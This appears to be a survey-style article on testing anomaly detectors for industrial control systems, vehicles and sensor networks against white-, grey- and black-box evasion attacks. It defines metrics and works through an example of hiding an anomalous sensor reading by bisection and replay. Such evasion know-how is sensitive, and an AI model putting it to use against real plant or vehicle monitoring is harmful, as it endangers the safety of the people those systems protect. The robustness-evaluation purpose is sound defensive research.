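# Testing the robustness of anomaly detectors with black-box, grey-box and white-box attacks

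## Anomaly detectors and what an attacker can know about them

An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal data look like and flags inputs that differ from them. Operators of water plants, power grids, vehicles and computer networks use these detectors because they have long records of normal operation but few records of faults or intrusions. The detector does not need a list of known attacks, so it can in principle catch new ones. However, an attacker can evade it with a harmful input that looks normal enough.

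How hard it is to produce such an input depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. White-box attacks use full knowledge of the detector, grey-box attacks use partial knowledge, and black-box attacks use no knowledge of its internals. But papers on anomaly detection apply these labels to quite different attackers, so a reader comparing their results has to know how each detector identifies anomalies and which parts of that process the attacker can see.

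### From input to verdict

Many detectors estimate what the input should look like under normal conditions. They then compute an anomaly score, which is the difference between this estimate and the actual input, and compare it with a fixed limit called the threshold.

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of producing the estimate for traffic on the CAN bus, the shared line over which a car's control units exchange messages. The first is reconstruction. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, is trained only on normal traffic. The compressed form has room for little besides the patterns that recur in that traffic, so the autoencoder rebuilds normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The second is prediction. A model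 forecasts the next message from the preceding ones, and the detector compares the forecast with the message that arrives.

For an input of n numbers, a reconstruction detector often uses the mean squared error as its score:

score(x) = (1/n) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the input and x̂ᵢ is the autoencoder's version of it. Because the errors are squared, one error of 3 adds as much to the sum as nine errors of 1.

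Forecast detectors need a little more work, since some sensors are harder to predict than others. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, give the formulas for one called the Graph Deviation Network. It treats sensors as the nodes of a graph, learns which of them depend on one another, and forecasts each sensor's next reading from recent readings in its neighbourhood. The raw error for a sensor is e = |x − x̂|. The detector then rescales it:

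s = (e − median) / interquartile range

The detector computes the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) from that sensor's own errors over time. It flags the sensor if s exceeds the threshold λ. To judge the whole network, it uses the largest s among all sensors, so one flagged sensor is enough to raise the alarm.

Suppose a tank-level sensor has a median error of 0.2 and an interquartile range of 0.1, and that λ is 5. A reading that misses the forecast by 0.9 scores 7, so the detector flags it. It would not flag an error of 0.7 or less. An attacker can reduce the error by changing the reading itself, or by changing the earlier and neighbouring readings the forecast uses, which moves the forecast. Xaviar and Ardakanian change only the neighbouring sensors' readings, not those of the sensor whose result they want to alter. Similarly, any change to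 an autoencoder's input also changes the rebuilt version, and the score depends on both.

The threshold usually comes from normal data as well. Longari and colleagues describe the typical procedure, in which the designer runs the trained model on a separate set of non-anomalous data and derives the threshold from its errors. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more true anomalies through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the need to keep both kinds of mistake very rare among the particular difficulties of anomaly detection. The threshold also determines how much error an attacker's input can produce without being flagged. Two evaluators who test the same trained network with different thresholds can therefore get different results for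 its robustness.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker adds a perturbation, usually written δ, to an anomalous input while the detector is in use, so that the detector passes it as normal. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) formulates this as an optimisation problem for detectors in water distribution systems. Given readings x that the detector flags, the attacker looks for a δ that makes the reconstruction error of x + δ small, stays within the limits the situation imposes, and leads the detector to classify x + δ as "safe". Most earlier work on evasion targeted classifiers, where the attacker works on the classification loss, but against a reconstruction detector the attacker has to work on the mean squared error instead.

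What a perturbation must preserve depends on the application. In image recognition, the altered picture should still look the same to a person. In the water setting, the attacker has already disturbed the physical process and only falsifies the readings that report it, so the altered readings need not preserve any trace of the disturbance. In a car, the injected message is itself the attack, such as a false sensor value or a forged command, and a perturbation that hides it may also stop it from working. Longari and colleagues therefore check whether their altered messages still carry the intended meaning. An evaluation that counted only missed detections would include harmless messages among the successful attacks.

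Some authors, such as Xaviar and Ardakanian, use "evasion" more broadly to include attacks that trigger a false alarm at a healthy sensor as well as those that suppress a true alarm.

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference at the training stage, for instance by inserting or modifying training samples. For an anomaly detector, this would shift what the model learns to treat as normal. Evasion leaves the trained model unchanged, so an evaluator can test one detector while varying only what the attacker knows. From here on, "attack" means evasion.

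### Gradients, queries and surrogates

Full knowledge of a detector helps an attacker mainly by letting them compute the gradient of its score. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, suppose a detector has three inputs and its gradient is (4, −1, 0). Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04, raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01, and raising the third by 0.01 barely changes it. An attacker who wants a lower score would reduce the first input, perhaps raise the second, and then recompute the gradient, because the slopes change as the input changes.

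Two standard attacks work this way. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, while projected gradient descent takes many and brings the input back inside the range of permitted changes after each one. Both need the gradient. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, associates exact gradients with complete access to the model, because an attacker who has the architecture and parameters can compute them directly. But full access does not guarantee useful gradients. Some models, such as decision trees, change their output in jumps, so they have no useful slopes, and some defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness.

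An attacker without the parameters can try to estimate the slopes using queries, which are inputs sent to the detector to see its score or verdict. If the detector returns a score, the attacker can change an input slightly and estimate the slope from the change in score. Vassilev and colleagues call this a score-based attack. If the detector returns only a verdict, the attacker has to search for the boundary between "normal" and "anomalous", which they call a decision-based attack. They report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That many queries are easy to send to an online service open to anyone, but much harder to send in a plant, where every failed attempt may draw an operator's attention.

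In the remaining route, the attacker trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and uses its gradients to craft the altered input before trying that input on the real detector. If it works there, the attack has transferred. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's answers to queries, others on data they have collected themselves. Vassilev and colleagues call the surrogate a "substitute", while Longari and colleagues mostly call it an "oracle". In the water study, "detection oracle" means almost the opposite, because it belongs to the white-box attacker, who can consult the detection scheme itself.

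An input made to fool one model can also fool another. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues report is that different models trained for the same task learn decision boundaries that intersect, so a change that crosses one boundary often crosses the other. The idea extends naturally to anomaly detectors. Two detectors trained on normal data from the same kind of machine will learn many of the same regularities, whatever their architecture, so an altered input that preserves those regularities should look normal to both.

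Transfer is far from certain, though. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) finds that success depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. A failed transfer in a robustness test may therefore mean that the target is strong, or only that the evaluator chose a poor surrogate. In the car study, some transferred perturbations even made the original attack easier to detect.

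### Training data, features, algorithm and parameters

The usual notation for what an attacker knows comes from *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the first ten years of research on attacks against machine learning. The notation is a tuple (an ordered list) with four entries, (D, X, f, w).

D is the training data, which for an anomaly detector means the recordings of normal operation from which the model learned. X is the feature set, meaning which sensors or message fields the detector takes in and in what form. The symbol f denotes the learning algorithm and the objective that training minimises, so an attacker who knows f would know, for example, that the detector is an autoencoder of a certain shape trained on mean squared error. The parameters w are the numbers that training produced. A hat marks partial or approximate knowledge, so D̂ might stand for recordings that the attacker collected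 independently from a similar machine.

*Wild Patterns* defines the three labels by how much of this tuple the attacker knows. A white-box, or perfect-knowledge, attacker knows all of (D, X, f, w). A grey-box, or limited-knowledge, attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters. For the black-box, or zero-knowledge, attacker, the review reports claims that attacks can succeed without substantial knowledge of any entry if the attacker can query the system. It qualifies the word "zero", because even this attacker effectively knows something about the training data, if not the exact samples. For example, anyone who attacks a car's detector knows that it was trained on car traffic.

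The notation is precise, but papers still disagree about what a black-box attacker knows. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* uses the same four entries and writes its black-box attacker as (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The X has no hat, so this attacker knows the features exactly. For images this gives the attacker almost nothing extra, since the features are the pixels, but in a car it gives the attacker more, because manufacturers often keep secret which bits of a message carry which signal.

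Erba and colleagues split the tuple in two. The data half, (D, X), covers what the attacker can observe and manipulate on the plant's network, and the defence half, (f, w), covers the detector. This split is helpful for physical systems because someone who taps the network can learn much of the data half while knowing little about the detector.

### What the tuple leaves out

The threshold is not a separate entry among the four. Erba and colleagues state that their white-box attacker also knows the exact thresholds and the current state of the detector's internal variables. Longari and colleagues list architecture and training data in their summary of each attacker's knowledge, but have no separate entry for the threshold. This omission matters because an attacker who can compute the score but does not know the threshold cannot tell when to stop changing the input. To be safe, the attacker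 would push the score well below any plausible threshold, which takes a larger perturbation. The same problem arises with the median and interquartile range in the Graph Deviation Network, since the detector's decision depends on them but they are not weights of the forecasting network.

Query access is also missing. *SoK* (2023), a critical review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, treats it as a separate dimension with two settings. In the first, the attacker cannot interact with the target before sending the final input. In the second, the attacker can send queries and adjust later ones based on earlier answers. Query access is distinct from knowledge of the parameters. In one of the paper's examples, a model can run on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where the attacker can query it without limit but never see its parameters. The form of the answer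 also matters, because a score reveals much more than a verdict alone.

Attackers also differ in which features they can read and which they can alter. Erba and colleagues define an unconstrained attacker, who reads and alters all n features, a partially constrained attacker, who reads all n but alters only k, and a fully constrained attacker, who reads and alters only those k. They add an attacker who has eavesdropped on only a limited amount of data. In their best case, the attacker picks the k most useful features, and in a more realistic case, the attacker gets whichever sensors are wired to one compromised substation. Two tests with the same k can therefore give the attacker features that differ greatly in usefulness.

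Other systems place different limits on what an attacker can read and change. On a CAN bus, every connected node can read every message, so an attacker who controls one node can observe all the traffic. Xaviar and Ardakanian assume that the critical sensor is protected and limit the number of other sensors the attacker can compromise. These limits are not knowledge in the sense of the tuple, but they can determine whether an attacker's knowledge is useful. A white-box attacker may compute the exact gradient and find that its largest components correspond to sensors they cannot compromise.

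Finally, the tuple does not cover defences added around the model or who moves first. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, points out that the defender moves first in a white-box test, and the attacker designs the attack after seeing the finished system. This test is harder to pass than one that uses only attacks fixed in advance.

### Three labels with several meanings

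The NIST taxonomy is the closest thing to a common standard. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). They call this a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Their definition includes adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and may know, for example, the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data.

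They also argue that black-box attacks are the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. This reasoning fits a cloud service well but fits an industrial detector poorly, since the detector may offer outsiders no interface.

The new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, now a public draft (Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), keeps the attacker's knowledge as one dimension of its taxonomy, beside goals, objectives and capabilities. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf rather than only return predictions. NIST (2026) announced it on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The March 2025 edition remains the finished version.

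Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) divide attacker knowledge differently in *CARE*, a framework for testing security detectors, which uses four levels. Their white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and a further "transparent-box" attacker also knows the defence methods around it. A detector that survives their white-box attack may therefore never have faced an attacker who knew about its defences, whereas the NIST definition of white-box includes that knowledge. They also class attacks that query the target as grey-box. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, does the same and acknowledges that this departs from custom, arguing that an attacker who gets information directly from the target through queries is no longer uninformed.

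| Source | Grey-box attacker | Black-box attacker | Who may query the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Anything between full and minimal knowledge | Minimal or no knowledge | Black-box attacker |
| Erba and colleagues | Label not used for their own attacks | Knows only that the detector uses deep learning | Not the black-box attacker |
| Longari and colleagues | Has the training data, not the architecture or parameters | Has neither, but has similar data | Neither; both rely on a surrogate |
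| Xaviar and Ardakanian | Knows the graph structure | Has query access and nothing else | Black-box attacker |
| Zhang and colleagues | Knows a part, such as how the detector extracts features | Knows little or nothing | Grey-box attacker |
| *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* | Has partial knowledge or can query | Has no access and relies on surrogates | Grey-box attacker |

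Vassilev and colleagues, like Xaviar and Ardakanian, use "black-box" for an attacker who sends queries and knows nothing else. Zhang and colleagues would call this attacker grey-box. Erba and colleagues rule such an attacker out because each query could raise the alarm in a water plant. That is a good reason in their setting, but it would not apply to a detector that the attacker could buy and probe at home.

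"Grey-box" is an even vaguer term, because the known part can be almost anything. In the car study, the attacker knows the training data. In the sensor study, the attacker knows the graph, and because the Graph Deviation Network learns its graph during training, knowing it reveals something about w. These two attackers know different parts of the tuple, and neither knows strictly more than the other, so drops in detection under different "grey-box" attacks are not directly comparable.

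*Defense Against the Dark Arts* noted in 2018 that authors used "black box" inconsistently, and asked them to specify how much access they give the attacker. The water and car studies show that the inconsistency remains. The unconstrained black-box attacker of Erba and colleagues can observe all the plant's sensor data but doesn't know the detector's architecture or parameters. Longari and colleagues call an attacker with nearly the same access grey-box. Their own black-box attacker has only separate data from a similar vehicle, which the experiment simulates with a disjoint part of the same dataset. The black-box results for water plants are therefore most comparable to the grey-box results for cars.

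## Measuring how well an attack works and what it costs

Two attackers with different knowledge of a detector may evade it equally often, but one may need twice the perturbation or set off dozens of alarms in the process. An evaluator comparing levels of knowledge therefore has to measure both an attack's effectiveness (how much it lowers detection) and its efficiency (what it takes to do so, such as the size of the perturbation or the number of alarms). Papers measure each in several ways and sometimes use the same name for different quantities.

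### Recall at a fixed threshold

Recall is the share of true anomalies that the detector flags. Suppose a test set has N anomalies, the attacker turns anomaly xᵢ into x′ᵢ, and the detector flags any input whose score s exceeds the threshold λ. Then

recall under attack = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(x′ᵢ) > λ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if not.

The evaluator fixes λ before the attack, usually by choosing a false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. *CivicBench* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated political video, allows 5%, because a fact-checker can follow up only a few false alarms. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) allows 1% for intrusion detectors that check network flows (numerical summaries of connections).

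*CivicBench* counts a generated clip as detected under attack only if no change within the permitted limits would stop it from being flagged. No attack can try every change, so the measured recall is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. For detectors built from decision trees, Zaro also obtained a lower bound, using an exact search that can prove that no evasion exists. Under the largest perturbations in the study, the recall of one such detector, a random forest, was between 98.8% and 99.3%.

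Recall is misleading on its own. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% under any attack, so *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) reports the false-alarm rate at every attack strength. Longari and colleagues report mainly recall, reasoning that their attacker does not alter benign traffic and so cannot change the false-alarm rate. This is reasonable as long as the reader knows the original rate.

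When a detector's recall is low before the attack, a small drop can be mistaken for robustness if the starting figure is missing. Zaro trained an autoencoder on benign traffic alone, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught on average only 4.6% of the attack flows. Under a strong attack its recall fell to 2.9%, a drop of less than two percentage points.

Recall under attack also covers only the kinds of anomaly in the test set. The four supervised detectors in the same study still detected between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks under moderate perturbation. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of training, the detectors caught on average between 22.8% and 76.2% of that family.

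### Evasion rate

To separate the attack's effect from the detector's ordinary misses, an evaluator can count only the anomalies that the detector caught before:

evasion rate = (anomalies caught before the attack and missed after it) / (anomalies caught before the attack)

If a detector flags 80 of 100 anomalies and an attack hides 40 of those 80, the evasion rate is 50% and recall falls from 80% to 40%. As long as the detector still misses the anomalies it missed before the attack, recall after the attack equals recall before it times (1 − evasion rate).

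Some papers use a different denominator. *SAGE-5GC* (2026), a set of guidelines for testing detectors in the core of 5G mobile networks, defines the evasion rate as the share of all modified attack samples that the detector misses, including those it would have missed without modification. *TabAttackBench* similarly defines its attack success rate as the share of all altered inputs that the model gets wrong. One of its models was 63.7% accurate on clean data, so this formula would give a success rate of about 36% even if the inputs were left unchanged.

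Counting only the anomalies that a detector caught before the attack can make evasion rates hard to compare, because different detectors catch different anomalies. Suppose detector A catches only the 20 most obvious of 100 anomalies and an attack hides 2 of them, while detector B catches 90 and the attack hides 30. A's evasion rate is 10% and B's is 33%, but B still catches 60 anomalies after the attack and A catches only 18.

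### AUROC under attack

Many papers on images avoid the threshold altogether and report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (1 / (N·M)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ( 1[s(aᵢ) > s(nⱼ)] + ½ · 1[s(aᵢ) = s(nⱼ)] )

Here a₁ to a_N are the anomalies and n₁ to n_M are the normal inputs. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, a random ranking gives 0.5 and a completely inverted ranking gives 0. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, relies on AUROC rather than accuracy because nobody has calibrated the detectors' thresholds for its data.

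However, AUROC can stay high while the detector misses every anomaly. Suppose an attack lowers every anomaly's score to just above the scores of 98% of normal inputs, and the threshold lets 99% of normal inputs pass. The AUROC is then 0.98, but recall is zero. Zaro's autoencoder came close to this without any attack on the detector. On one family of anomalies, floods of traffic from many machines, it had an AUROC of 0.959 but caught only 0.6% of the flows. *ARAE* (2020), on training autoencoders to resist attack, also found that two detectors with equal AUROC could differ by more than half in their false-alarm rates at the same recall.

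A low AUROC under attack is also hard to interpret unless the paper states which inputs the attacker changed. *ARAE* alters only normal images, *RAID* alters both classes, and *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) makes the perturbation depend on whether the image is normal or anomalous. For example, a detector might give every anomaly a score of 0.8 and every normal input 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5. If the attacker raises the normal inputs to 0.9 and leaves the anomalies alone, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The attack has caused false alarms but no evasion, because the detector still flags every anomaly.

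In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), projected gradient descent reduced an undefended autoencoder's average AUROC on handwritten digits from 0.964 to 0.051. The attack almost completely inverted the detector's ranking, but AUROC alone does not measure the share of anomalies that would get past a threshold set in advance.

*RAID* gives another meaning to "attack success rate", the fall in AUROC as a percentage of its clean value. An attack that takes a detector from 0.95 to 0.5, where it ranks no better than chance, then has a success rate of only 47%. For time series, *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) found that some ROC-type measures can rate the best of many no-skill signals as highly as a leading detector, although none of the measures did so when only one such signal was allowed.

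### Perturbation size

The usual measures of a perturbation δ are three norms:

- L0 is the number of features the attacker changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any one feature, max |δᵢ|.

For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), L0 is 2, L2 is 0.5 and L∞ is 0.4. L0 matters to an attacker who has to break into each sensor separately, while L∞ matters more to one who must keep every reading within a plausible range. The measure used in the car study is the average L∞ over the malicious packets.

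These numbers are hard to interpret without the scale of the features. Zaro sets its L∞ limits on a standardised logarithmic scale and converts them to ordinary units. A limit of 0.05 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.18, a limit of 0.2 by about 1.9, and a limit of 0.5 by about 5. Zaro therefore treats the 0.5 limit as a stress test and leaves it out of the main robustness score.

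### Queries and alarms

Evaluators of black-box attacks usually count the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is incomplete, because a query that the system flags can get an account suspended or an address blocked, while one that passes costs almost nothing. They propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

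where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number flagged, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. The true costs vary between systems, so they ask authors to report both counts and let readers insert their own prices.

One study tested existing attacks that use only the model's verdict on an image classifier, counting a query as flagged if the classifier assigned it to the class the attacker was trying to escape. At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged, while RayS needed 328, of which 244 were flagged. RayS had a higher share of its queries flagged but would have raised far fewer alarms, so the number of flagged queries is more useful than the percentage.

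Lowering one count can also raise the other. One stealthy attack that Debenedetti and colleagues designed cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but it needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They consider it worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) has since proposed attacks that minimise the total cost for any ratio between the two costs.

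Every query that an anomaly detector flags raises an alarm. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even the stealthy attacks make a few hundred flagged queries, which is plenty to alert a defender.

### Time and data

Time per input is how long the attacker takes to alter one anomaly on stated hardware. It matters most where readings arrive on a fixed schedule, which is why researchers time their attacks in experiments on water plants. An attack that takes a minute is of little use against a sensor that reports every ten seconds, unless the attacker can prepare it in advance.

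*RDI* (2025) proposes an index of robustness that saves the evaluator computing time because it needs no attack. The index is calculated from the distances within and between the groups into which a classifier sorts its inputs, and it takes about one thirtieth of the time of a test with projected gradient descent. But it does not measure the resources an attacker needs, and it depends on several classes, which a detector trained only on normal data does not learn.

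The resources an attack requires also include data, such as hours of recorded normal operation to train a surrogate or a single normal reading to replay.

### An example with two sensors

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and normally agree. The detector replaces both readings with their average and uses the mean squared error as its score. Each reading differs from the average by half the gap between the two, so the score is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Scores up to 0.01 pass, so the readings may differ by at most 0.2. The attacker wants to hide the reading (0.9, 0.3), which scores 0.09.

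The white-box attacker knows the formula and the threshold. The gap has to shrink from 0.6 to 0.2, and lowering the first reading by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 does this with the smallest L2 and L∞. The result, (0.7, 0.5), scores exactly 0.01. If L0 mattered more, the attacker could change only one reading, by 0.4.

The grey-box attacker knows the formula but not the threshold, and guesses 0.0025 to be safe. This guess requires a gap of 0.1, so each reading has to move by 0.25, a quarter more than necessary. If the attacker had guessed too high instead, the altered reading would have raised an alarm.

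The black-box attacker has one recorded normal reading, (0.5, 0.5), and can see the detector's verdicts. This attacker searches the straight line between the anomaly and the normal reading by bisection, halving the interval each time:

1. Halfway along, (0.7, 0.4) scores 0.0225, and the detector flags it.
2. Three quarters of the way along, (0.6, 0.45) scores about 0.0056 and passes.
3. At 62.5%, (0.65, 0.425) scores about 0.0127, and the detector flags it.
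4. At 68.75%, (0.625, 0.4375) scores about 0.0088 and passes.

The attacker stops there, after four queries and two alarms.

The attacker could also have skipped the search and replayed the normal reading on both sensors, which scores 0. If the attacker controlled only the second sensor, the replay would give (0.9, 0.5), which scores 0.04 and raises an alarm. Controlling only the first would give (0.5, 0.3), which scores exactly 0.01 and just passes.

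| Attack | Final reading | Verdict | L2 | L∞ | Queries | Alarms while searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | (0.7, 0.5) | Passes | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey-box | (0.65, 0.55) | Passes | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Black-box, bisection | (0.625, 0.4375) | Passes | 0.31 | 0.275 | 4 | 2 |
| Replay on both sensors | (0.5, 0.5) | Passes | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay on the second sensor | (0.9, 0.5) | Flagged | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

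The first four attacks are equally effective here, but their ranking by size of change depends on the norm. The grey-box attack needs a smaller change than the bisection under L∞ but a larger one under L2. The replay needs the largest change, requires no knowledge of the detector and raises no alarm.

### Measures for tabular data

With images, a small norm roughly means that people will not notice the change. With tables of sensor readings or transaction records there is no picture to look at, so *TabAttackBench* uses four measures. Proximity is the distance between the original and the altered input, and sparsity is the number of altered features. Sensitivity divides each change by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so that changing a feature that hardly ever varies costs more. Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features normally vary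 together:

MD = √( (x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ )

V is the covariance matrix of the data. The benchmark counts an altered input as an outlier if this distance exceeds a limit derived from the chi-squared distribution.

These measures distinguish attacks that have similar success rates. On one dataset of 105 features, projected gradient descent moved inputs by an L2 distance of up to 4.42, and practically all of them became outliers. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, moved inputs by at most 0.13 and produced outliers 14% to 34% of the time. However, an attack that does nothing can score well on these averages. In one case the Carlini and Wagner attack changed no features, so its distance was zero, the best possible score.

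The deviation formula also needs care when the original input is an anomaly. In the two-sensor example, suppose both sensors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9. The white-box change (−0.2, +0.2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5, well over the 5% limit of 2.4 for two features, because the sensors rarely move in opposite directions. But here the change brings the two readings closer together. Measured from the centre of normal data at (0.5, 0.5), the anomaly lies at a distance of 6.7 and the altered reading at only 2.3, which is inside the limit. Testers should therefore measure deviation from normal data, since the attacker is trying to move away from the original input.

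### Counting evasions jointly

Suppose a detector catches 100 anomalies. A white-box attack hides 60 of them, and a black-box attack hides 45, including 30 that the white-box attack also hides. At least one attack hides 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 anomalies, so recall on these 100 falls to 25%. Counting only the stronger attack would give a recall of 40%.

The overlap has to come from the individual results. If a paper gives only the rates of 60% and 45%, the two attacks together might hide as few as 60 anomalies or all 100. The general formula takes the worst outcome for each anomaly before averaging:

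joint recall = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ 1[s(xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾) > λ]

where xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ is the version of anomaly i that attack a produces.

A black-box attack can find something that a white-box attack misses, because each attack is only one of the search procedures that an attacker with a given level of knowledge might run. An attacker with full knowledge can also run the black-box attack, so in this example 75 is the better estimate of what such an attacker can achieve.

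Attacks that use more information about the detector often lower its performance more. *RODEO* (2025) reports that a detector of unfamiliar images had an average AUROC of 87.4% on clean data, 85.6% under a black-box attack and 70.2% under a white-box attack using 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent. Zaro found the opposite for a convolutional network. At an L∞ limit of 0.2, white-box gradient descent left recall at 97.0%, while a black-box attack with access to the network's scores reduced it to 90.9%. Part of the difference may come from the samples, because the black-box attack was run on a smaller set in which rare attack families had more weight.

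The strongest attack can change with the dataset. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), an adaptive attack lowered AUROC to 67.1% on one set of factory images, compared with 76.2% under ordinary projected gradient descent. On another set, projected gradient descent was slightly stronger.

### Success against budget

Testing at a single perturbation limit can miss a sharp drop in detection at a slightly higher one. The convolutional network that Zaro tested had a recall of 99.3% against the black-box attack at a limit of 0.1, 90.9% at 0.2 and 18.7% at 0.5. An evaluator who stopped at 0.1 would have concluded that the network was almost immune. Plotting recall or evasion rate against the attack budget shows where detection fails. The budget can also be a number of queries, altered sensors or alarms.

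Such a curve also exposes faulty attacks. Every change that fits within a small limit also fits within a larger one, so the best possible success rate can never fall as the limit rises. If the measured rate falls, the attack is missing changes that worked at a smaller limit. *TabAttackBench* reports this for an iterative gradient attack on a transformer model, where success on one dataset dropped from 100% to about 40% at the largest limits. When the step size was cut from 0.2 to 0.05 and the number of steps doubled to 20, success stayed high throughout.

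Running an attack again at every limit is expensive. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that works on each input, and one run then gives the whole curve. If dᵢ is the smallest successful perturbation found for anomaly i, recall at budget ε is the share of anomalies with dᵢ > ε. (Anomalies that the detector misses from the start have dᵢ = 0.)

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July, combine many such attacks under a limit on computation. Their work is on image classifiers, so their curves show the share of images still classified correctly, where an anomaly detector's would show recall. For each image they take the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool finds, and they call the resulting curve the attack frontier. They then score an attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

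score = (R − A) / (R − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the frontier, and R is the area if no attack worked. All three are measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. With R = 0.5, A* = 0.2 and A = 0.23, the score is (0.5 − 0.23)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.9.

Running the entire pool of attacks on every model would take too many queries, so a procedure builds a smaller ensemble step by step, starting with no attacks. At each step, it considers giving more queries to each attack in the pool and picks the increase that raises the average score most per added query. It stops when it reaches the total query limit or when no increase raises the score. Some attacks end up with only 100 or 200 queries because running them longer rarely improved the result.

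Ensembles of attacks using 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image were built on 17 models, then compared on 13 others with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many robustness rankings rely on. At 12,000 queries, the ensembles came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models under L2 and on 10 of 13 under L∞. Their advantage was smaller at the single perturbation limits that AutoAttack normally uses, where AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average under L∞.

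More important for evaluators, the choice of limit strongly affects how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended models by their robustness to AutoAttack at different L2 limits, 17 moved by at least five places.

The ensembles also allow a test to stop early. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, the new model has done worse and needs no further testing.

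These "queries" are passes through the model, including the backward passes that compute gradients. They measure the evaluator's computing effort and are unrelated to alarms. All the attacks in the pool are white-box and gradient-based, so the authors warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients. They note that black-box attacks could be added, since the method needs only a distance for each input. The frontier also depends on the pool, so a high score shows only that an attack comes close to the best of those the authors tried.

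### When a successful evasion is harmless

An attacker who changes an anomaly enough may turn it into normal data, which the detector is right to pass, but so far every altered input that passes has counted as a success. Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of an attack that closes valves to cut off a water supply. If the perturbation opens the valves again, the attack evades the detector but no longer cuts off the water.

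Their method filters out such cases in four steps:

1. The evaluator trains the detector under test and, on the same data, some "support models" of a different kind that only separate normal from anomalous samples.
2. The evaluator attacks the detector and keeps the altered anomalies that it passes as normal.
3. The support models vote on each of these. If a majority call it normal, the evaluator discards it as harmless.
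4. The evaluator computes the empirical robustness from the rest, which is the size of the perturbation relative to the size of the original sample, ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, averaged over the samples.

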